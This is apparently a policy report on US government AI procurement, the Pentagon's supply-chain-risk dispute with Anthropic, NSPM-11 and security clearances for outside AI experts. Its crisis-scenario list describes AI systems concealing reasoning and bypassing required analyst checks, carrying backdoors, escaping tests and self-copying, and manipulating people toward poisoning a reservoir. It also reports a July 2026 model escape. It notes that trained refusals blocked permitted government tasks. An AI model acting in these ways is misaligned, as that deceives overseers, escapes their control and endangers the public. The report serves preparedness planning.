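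Agencies had 180 days before M-25-22 applied to new contracts. To prepare, the Justice Department set up working groups that included privacy specialists to review its contract clauses, according to IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process*. Agencies had a later deadline, 29 December 2025, for updating their wider AI policies.

GSA has since worked on more specific rules for large language models, and it took comments on a revised draft until 3 August 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors preferred the revision to the first version but wanted further changes.

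GSA also negotiates deals for the whole government through OneGov. In August 2025 it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its USAi platform gives agencies several companies' models in one place and charges by use, because GSA does not expect most employees to use it heavily. GSA runs the same tests on successive versions of models, partly to see whether a new model justifies its often much higher price.

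Shared contracts should help small agencies most, because those agencies have few people who could negotiate with an AI company. Shared contracts also make it easier to change supplier. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s, and warned against committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista just before a Google overtakes it. But standard terms may leave out something a particular agency needs.

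### The GAO audit

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and VA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department about difficulties in buying AI. Six problem areas came up at all five agencies:

| Problem area | An example from the audit |
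|---|---|
| Access to experts | VA staff buying a system for benefits claims lacked the technical knowledge to set good criteria for comparing bids |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners, because it had not secured the rights |
| Time frames and types of contract | Army officials said that five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI |
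| Requirements and contract terms | Maven, which analyses imagery for possible military targets, began without clear requirements and could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries |
| Testing and continuous evaluation | Officials at NIST said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet |
| Price and total cost | A vendor asked for about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software on a new Army combat vehicle |

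The Army rejected the last proposal, which would have cost it more than $500 million a year in licence fees. That figure implies a fleet of at least roughly 1,600 vehicles.

The audit is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't show how common or costly they are. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and warns that they do not represent all federal AI. Only four use generative AI. The rest include face matching at airports and software that detects seizures. The contracts also predate M-25-22, so they can't show whether the new rules are working.

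M-25-22 tells agencies to share knowledge through an online repository that GSA runs, but none of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. In January 2023, for example, VA retired a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. VA did not document the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. GAO recommended that each agency require such records, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

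### Missing safeguards

A Brookings study covered many more systems in less depth. It drew on the lists of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025, job advertisements, and interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. The number of reported uses rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, across 41 agencies. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total. Among projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

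Safeguards have not kept up with agencies' use of AI. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies may have tested some of these systems without reporting it, but neither Congress nor the public can tell which ones had proper checks.

Agencies can also use the definition of "high-impact" to avoid the rules. The study identified 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be formally accurate, but a busy investigator could follow the system's suggestion nearly every time.

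Agencies also compile the lists themselves and disagree about what counts as a use, and the Pentagon does not have to take part. For defence purchases, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) is a better source. It examines whether the guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the process that the Pentagon requires for most software programmes, is specific enough for buying AI.

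Lugo and Davis invented two programmes because following real ones would have taken years. The first was for an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The second was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They worked through the planning phase of each and checked at five points what a programme team should do according to the official guidance. If the guidance was adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the weakness was specific to AI.

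They rated the guidance for the AI system "explicit", "partial" or "absent" on each point. Only testing and evaluation earned "explicit", and that depended on supplementary documents that a team might overlook. The other four were "partial":

- data governance and data rights;
- cybersecurity and the ability to trace a release back to its data and model;
- management of the system after it enters service;
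- human oversight.

The gap in managing a system after it enters service matters most for keeping a model current. If the targeting system was trained on images of desert terrain and the unit moves to a forest, the system's accuracy may drop even though nobody has changed the software. The guidance requires monitoring, but gives no standard way to detect this drift and no threshold at which a team must retrain the model or seek a new authorisation. Lugo and Davis warn that a team may therefore treat a substantial change to a model as a routine software update. They recommend adding a branch for AI to the pathway, in which planning documents would have to define when to retrain a model, return to an earlier version or seek reauthorisation.

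These ratings come from one analyst's reading of the guidance, and the study does not cover how real teams behave. An experienced team could set its own drift threshold. The findings also apply less to a portal like GenAI.mil, where staff use a commercial model for office work, than to AI built into military equipment. The concern seems well founded for that equipment, because a team that leaves drift monitoring out of the contract may later have to pay extra for it or go without.

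### The case for adopting AI faster

*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that slow government adoption of AI is itself dangerous. It claims that the government is behind the private sector and will probably fall further behind. Scarce technical staff, old computer systems and slow procurement will persist, while companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next generation of models. Even if the government's delay stays the same, faster progress makes each year of delay more harmful.

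Forethought describes two ways this could end badly. In the first, "state capacity collapse", the government becomes too weak to check advanced models, supervise AI companies or respond to an AI-enabled attack. In the second, a crisis pushes agencies into adopting powerful systems all at once, with little time for testing or training. By then the systems would be more capable, and more dangerous if they failed, and the government would probably have less bargaining power over a few dominant suppliers. Adopting AI gradually from now on would avoid the rush and give agencies time to learn.

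The argument depends partly on how one measures the gap. If AI ability doubled every year and the government stayed one year behind, it would always have half the leaders' ability, but the absolute difference would double each year. A constant ratio might be enough for a regulator checking companies' models, but it would not be enough for a defender facing attacks that its tools cannot stop at all.

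The collapse scenario remains speculative, and the evidence since Forethought wrote is mixed. Reported civilian uses of AI have grown fivefold in two years, and GenAI.mil's user numbers suggest that the military is willing to use AI. But counts of users or projects do not measure whether an agency has become more capable, and a chatbot that drafts emails would do little to help a government facing a serious cyberattack.

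The rushed scenario has a small precedent at FEMA, which wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. The agency could not meet its deadlines by awarding a new contract in the usual way, so it used an existing one. This limited the terms it could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the system. Forethought would predict a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which slow official procurement leads agencies to use faster routes with weaker safeguards.

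The same case supports the opposite worry, that the government buys AI faster than it can test it. So does Maven, because the Pentagon left out clear requirements in order to acquire new capabilities quickly. Forethought accepts that hasty adoption could lead to unsafe deployments, give suppliers too much influence or encourage an arms race. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* still thought the essay needed to discuss such risks more thoroughly, starting with the government's growing dependence on AI.

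In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses NSPM-11 of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum requires agencies to obey the law, but its accountability pillar makes compliance the responsibility of the same commanders and agency heads who have orders to adopt AI quickly. It assigns no independent body to check them. A bipartisan Senate bill, which Vincent (2026) reported on in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would add some outside pressure by having the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

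Forethought's case for starting early also assumes that agencies learn from early projects. GAO's findings cast doubt on this, because an agency that doesn't record its mistakes can adopt AI gradually for years and still be unprepared in a crisis. Maven is more encouraging, because after its poor start, its managers added performance requirements to later contracts and used small contracts to test several vendors' products before committing to larger purchases.

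Agencies could cut many of the delays in buying models without reducing safety. A year of internal contract approval, for example, doesn't show whether a model works, and agencies could shorten it without dropping any tests. Cutting the security assessment or the right to test after the award would be riskier, particularly for systems that affect someone's benefits or liberty, or that recommend military targets. For low-risk office work, an agency could reasonably start using a model while testing continues, as long as it can switch the model off.

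To buy models faster and test them better, the government needs people who understand AI to write the requirements, compare the bids and notice when a model starts to fail. A Brookings study published in April 2026 found that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

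## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations in court, winning against one in August and losing against the other in September.

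### The contract and its limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, Anthropic received one of the Pentagon's four frontier AI agreements.

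National security staff used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always banned the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, even ones the contract allows. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The difference between contractual bans and trained refusals later mattered in court.

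In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated over the bans by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which probably left Michael little room to compromise.

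### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

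Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation a day later. On the morning of 4 March, Michael nevertheless sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the official letter the same day.

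### What a designation does

Congress created both powers to keep untrustworthy technology out of government systems. They differ in wording and reach:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
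| Main effect | Excludes the supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Bars an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Outcome in 2026 | Unlawful, according to a federal court in California | Upheld 2–1 by the appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes require the official in charge to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion, unless the matter is urgent.

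If a contractor builds an Army command system that includes Claude, a section 3252 designation can force the contractor to replace Claude in that system. But section 3252 gives the Pentagon no power to stop the contractor's lawyers from using Claude to review office leases, which Hegseth's announcement would have prohibited. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department took a much narrower position in court than Hegseth had. It said the designation left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

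Many companies reacted more strongly than the law required. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them may be sensible for a company with a large defence contract, because replacing a model usually costs much less than losing the contract.

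### The California ruling

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The central claim was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

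Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own documents. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The two bans had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael had also warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

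Lin's reasoning is less convincing on one point. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. But Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that it would. The memo is better evidence of retaliation, and Michael's hopeful email makes it hard to believe he regarded Anthropic as a saboteur.

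Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process and the requirements of section 3252. She rejected a claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

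On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and because a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation then under way abroad.

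Lin had seen little danger in what appears to be the same dispute. By her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The majority of the appeals judges also held that a company can be a "supply chain risk" without bad intentions. They gave the statute's verbs their dictionary meanings, so "manipulate" could simply mean to control and "deny" could mean to decline to allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

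Henderson thought Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk.

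The words "any person" give the majority some support, because section 3252 refers only to "an adversary". Yet "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history also supports a narrower meaning than the dictionary definition.

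The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both interpretations could be right. They disagree more directly on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

### The rehearing request

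On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth denied it the advance notice that Congress required.

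The request for the full court to hear the case was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are fairly weak evidence, since appeals courts grant few such requests. If the full court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court.

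### The clauses in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both lawsuits were pending. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it partly as an attempt to prevent similar disputes.

The first, part of the assurance pillar, concerns control over a model after purchase. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds the words "without prior approval", so a supplier may still update a model if the government agrees.

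How easily a supplier can comply with the clause depends on where the model runs. Anthropic had no access to the models on the Pentagon's systems, and replacing one meant delivering a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. But a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can usually change it or switch it off at any time, which makes the clause harder to satisfy. An agency could host the model itself, but it would then have to protect the weights. It is unclear whether the clause covers refusals that a developer trains into a model before delivery.

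The second clause requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. They must do so as far as the law permits, either "for default" or "for convenience". The government can end a contract for default if the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, and the contractor may have to pay the government's extra costs. If the government simply no longer wants the contract, it can end it for convenience, and it normally pays for work already done.

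The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal would not be enough, but the agency makes that judgement itself. An agency that relies on the company's model for urgent work would also need an exception, or at least enough time to install a replacement.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is that if a company's terms of service override military orders, unelected executives decide what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither controls those terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

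This uncertainty can be dangerous even if the supplier means well. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for an answer. Lawfare reported that the government also feared hidden guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon can test each model before using it, but tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. The fear is therefore reasonable, although it applies to other companies' models too.

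Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its product fails. Language models make mistakes that even their makers cannot fully predict, and a mistaken strike may kill people before anyone can correct it. A promise to stay within the law also offers less protection where the law is out of date. Following one person across phone records, purchases and camera footage used to take many hours. AI could do this for millions of people, and some of that might be legal only because lawmakers never thought it possible. NSPM-11 bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which leaves this gap open.

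The company also argues that it should be free to refuse. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

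The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to threaten every company that deals with Anthropic. The Pentagon could have told contractors which models to leave out of military systems without calling Anthropic a security threat. That would have addressed the strongest argument for a formal designation, which is that other contractors had built Claude into their products, so the Pentagon would still have depended on it after cancelling its own contract.

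Anthropic's right to refuse is easiest to defend while the Pentagon has good alternatives. If one company's model were far ahead of all others, the company's refusal could determine what the military was able to do, whether or not the company wanted that power.

### Depending on a few suppliers

The military already relied on Claude when the two sides tried to settle their disagreement, so neither could end the arrangement without serious harm to itself. In September, after the six-month phase-out should have ended, the Pentagon was still replacing Claude, although the California injunction may have caused part of the delay.

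Replacing a supplier can take much longer than phasing one out. If a new company began vetting at the start of the six-month phase-out and needed 18 months, as Anthropic did, it would be ready a year after the phase-out ended. The Pentagon could shorten this gap because it already had agreements with Anthropic's competitors, and in May it announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. A second supplier is useful in an emergency only if it already has its clearances and a working system.

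Excluding a company also means losing access to its later models, whose value nobody knows in advance. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. The government apparently thought it would lose too much by doing without Anthropic's best model for cybersecurity.

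Buying from several vendors protects the military against one company's refusal, but it offers less protection if many AI researchers share the same objection. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But some OpenAI and Google employees took Anthropic's side in court. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions over Maven.

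Contracts could settle several of these questions before a crisis:

- which uses the supplier excludes, and whether the model refuses them or the contract merely forbids them;
- who can approve an exception, and how quickly;
- how long the supplier must support its existing model if the two sides fall out;
- how other contractors should remove the model from their products.

An agreement like this would reveal a deep disagreement about autonomous weapons while the Pentagon still had time to choose another supplier, though it would not resolve the disagreement. An official could also insist on the right to keep running the current version of a model after a contract ends. That would prevent a sudden loss of access, but the version would soon fall behind newer models.

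The government's response may make such contracts harder to obtain. A company considering defence work must now consider that a disagreement over terms could also frighten away its civilian customers. Some developers will accept that risk because military contracts are valuable. Others may avoid defence work, which would leave the Pentagon depending on even fewer suppliers.

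## Clearing experts and protecting AI developers

Most people who know frontier models well work outside government and have no security clearance. Before an agency can show them classified information, it usually has to hire them or sign a contract, and then wait for the clearance. In 2026, applicants from industry waited about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. The companies that employ these experts also hold model weights that a foreign government might try to steal. NSPM-11 ordered a reserve of outside experts and offered developers help with their security.

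### How the government grants a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, has to sponsor the applicant. The process then has three stages:

1. Initiation: the applicant gives fingerprints and fills out a long questionnaire about past jobs, homes, finances, drug use and foreign contacts.
2. Investigation: investigators check records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of this work.
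3. Adjudication: an official weighs the findings against national guidelines and decides whether the applicant is eligible.

Even with a clearance, people may see only the secrets their work requires. Some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, needs a further review.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported the latest average waits for industry applicants, which DCSA presented to an advisory committee in 2026:

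| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

It is hard to tell from these totals whether waits are getting longer, because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. On that basis, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025. The new figures include the slowest cases, so they would be higher even if waits had not changed.

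Investigations, at least, have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council oversees federal vetting, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) compares investigation times on the old basis. The time for high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 days in spring 2026. Counting every case, the average was 82 days, against a goal of 45. GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, before this improvement.

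The backlog is growing again. According to the same progress report, DCSA's pending cases fell to 101,000 in early 2026 but rose to 121,000 by the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a June figure of over 152,000 and doesn't explain the difference. Part of the increase comes from continuous vetting, which runs automated checks on people who already have clearances. Cases in which an alert needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. An open alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, and companies have no reliable date for when DCSA will resolve it.

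DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Even if every investigation finished instantly, the average Top Secret applicant would still wait 146 days. A separate service, used by 39 of 68 agencies, automates adjudication for simpler cases, but these are unlikely to include an AI researcher with relatives abroad and shares in several companies.

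About 80% of workers can start before their vetting ends, because agencies make a preliminary decision based on fingerprints and the most useful record checks. That decision took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs in spring 2026, although only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. Starting work does not by itself give someone access to classified information. Some employers still have long queues. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is rebuilding its workforce after cuts in 2025, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

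### Obstacles for AI specialists

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks of a crisis. The think tank interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and concluded that current hiring and clearance procedures are far too slow.

Citizenship is the firmest barrier, since only US citizens can get a clearance and immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI talent. In exceptional cases, the government can give non-citizens limited access to particular information. Citizens born abroad are eligible, but investigators have more foreign relatives and contacts to check, which can be slow if the records are in another country.

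Past drug use can also count against an applicant. Some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use that ended several years ago. The study found that waivers exist but follow no consistent standard. An applicant might therefore fail at one agency and pass at another.

For employees of AI companies, money may be a bigger problem than the background check. Many hold stock or stock options, and federal conflict-of-interest rules limit officials' work on matters that affect their own wealth. Someone joining the government for three weeks is unlikely to sell shares that may be worth millions. Pay is less of an obstacle for such a short stay if the company keeps paying their salary, but not every hiring route allows this.

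Cleared experts can read sensitive compartmented information only in approved rooms, and they normally have to leave their phones outside. Few AI companies designed their offices to include such rooms. A researcher in San Francisco without one nearby might have to travel to read a single document, and could not discuss it with colleagues back at the office.

### Seven crises and the routes into government

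The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy built its argument on seven scenarios that it considered plausible within two to five years:

- A commercial model works out secret details of US spy-satellite coverage from public sources.
- A Pentagon system that watches for strategic threats issues alerts without the required checks by two analysts, then conceals its reasoning.
- A hostile state activates a hidden "backdoor" in an AI system used by critical infrastructure.
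- An AI agent built for American cyber espionage escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design abilities.
- An attacker gets round a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- An AI agent at a drug company designs a toxic compound and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

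The scenarios came from a survey of AI security practitioners. The researchers kept only those in which outside experts would add substantially to what the government could already do. The list shows what the government would need the experts for, but not how often, because the researchers gave no probabilities. One part of it looks less speculative after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

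The infrastructure case shows why clearances matter. In the study's detailed version, power grid operators use an AI system to detect cyberattacks. Just after a foreign adversary invades a US ally, the operators notice unexplained changes in power flows, while the system reports that everything is normal. They can't simply switch it off, because the grid depends on it for defence, but leaving it on may help the attackers. Experts would have to find the backdoor, work out what triggers it and design a safe way for people to take over. Secret intelligence about the adversary's methods could save them a lot of time.

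The study examined three main ways to hire such people without the usual competition:

| Route | Who is eligible | Typical time to hire | Pay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Agency and employer can share the cost | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
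| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can delay it | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Usually anyone, depending on the exception | Weeks or months | Federal pay scale | Agency pays everything, and some appointments last only 30–60 days |

Even these quicker routes have taken three to six months on average. Contracts can be faster if the government prepares them in advance. Setting up a contract that lets agencies order work as needed takes several months or more, but each later order takes only weeks, or up to two months. Contractors also face looser rules on shareholdings. They may advise and carry out technical work, but an official must make any decisions that involve government discretion, and the agency needs enough expertise of its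 own to question the advice.

### From the first call to the first briefing

Suppose the power grid is already behaving strangely when an agency calls an American who searches models for backdoors at an AI company. The expert has never held a clearance and owns stock in the company.

The agency cannot use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because it excludes companies. It chooses Schedule A instead and, by treating the case as urgent, makes an offer in 30 days. During that month, ethics lawyers decide which matters the expert must avoid. One solution is to make the expert a "special government employee", who may serve up to 130 days a year under lighter conflict-of-interest rules. The agency then sponsors a Top Secret clearance. If the clearance takes the industry average of 243 days, the expert becomes eligible about nine months after the call. The review for compartmented information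 may add time, as may issuing badges, computers and accounts, which normally takes agencies a few weeks.

An interim clearance, which lets someone begin classified work after an initial review, can save several months, according to experts consulted for the study. If it saved four months, the first briefing would still take place about five months after the call. Some agencies also restrict interim clearances so heavily that the expert might not be able to see the relevant intelligence.

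The agency could get some help much sooner by giving the expert the model without the classified intelligence. A foreign state's attack does not make the grid operators' system classified, so the expert could start looking for the backdoor under an ordinary contract. But without the intelligence, the expert might spend weeks testing triggers that officials already knew the adversary never used.

If the agency had hired and cleared the expert a year earlier, the briefing could take place within days. This is the reasoning behind the study's main proposal, a National AI Reserve Corps. Reservists would keep their normal jobs, get clearances when they joined and train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so clearing 500 reservists would cost at least $2.5 million, far less than employing 500 specialists permanently.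 The government would have to keep the clearances active, since a contractor who goes more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

The study's other recommendations are to:

- list the AI security experts already in each agency;
- add crisis clauses to contracts and keep some experts on retainer;
- create a hiring route that includes company staff;
- speed up clearances, with consistent rules on drug use;
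- hire recruiters who can judge technical candidates.

A reserve would not remove every conflict. If a company's own model caused the crisis, the company and the government would need its best people at the same time. Reservists might also have to investigate their own employer's product or a competitor's. The study suggests keeping such reservists away from certain information and decisions, but in a small field this could exclude the people who know the model best.

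### The Strategic Reserve and the Tech Force

The White House took up the idea of a reserve in June 2026. In a memorandum, NSPM-11, it told the federal personnel office, OPM, to "initiate efforts" by 3 October to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM must coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security and consult the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others.

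The wording sets no size for the reserve and no date by which the first expert must be available, and it does not guarantee that members will be cleared before a crisis. OPM could therefore meet the deadline just by starting to plan. Small Wars Journal called the concept "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among its practical problems. Homeland Security's role may also discourage recruits. Several researchers at frontier companies told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that they would be less likely to join a programme sponsored by that department, citing its bureaucracy and objections to its work.

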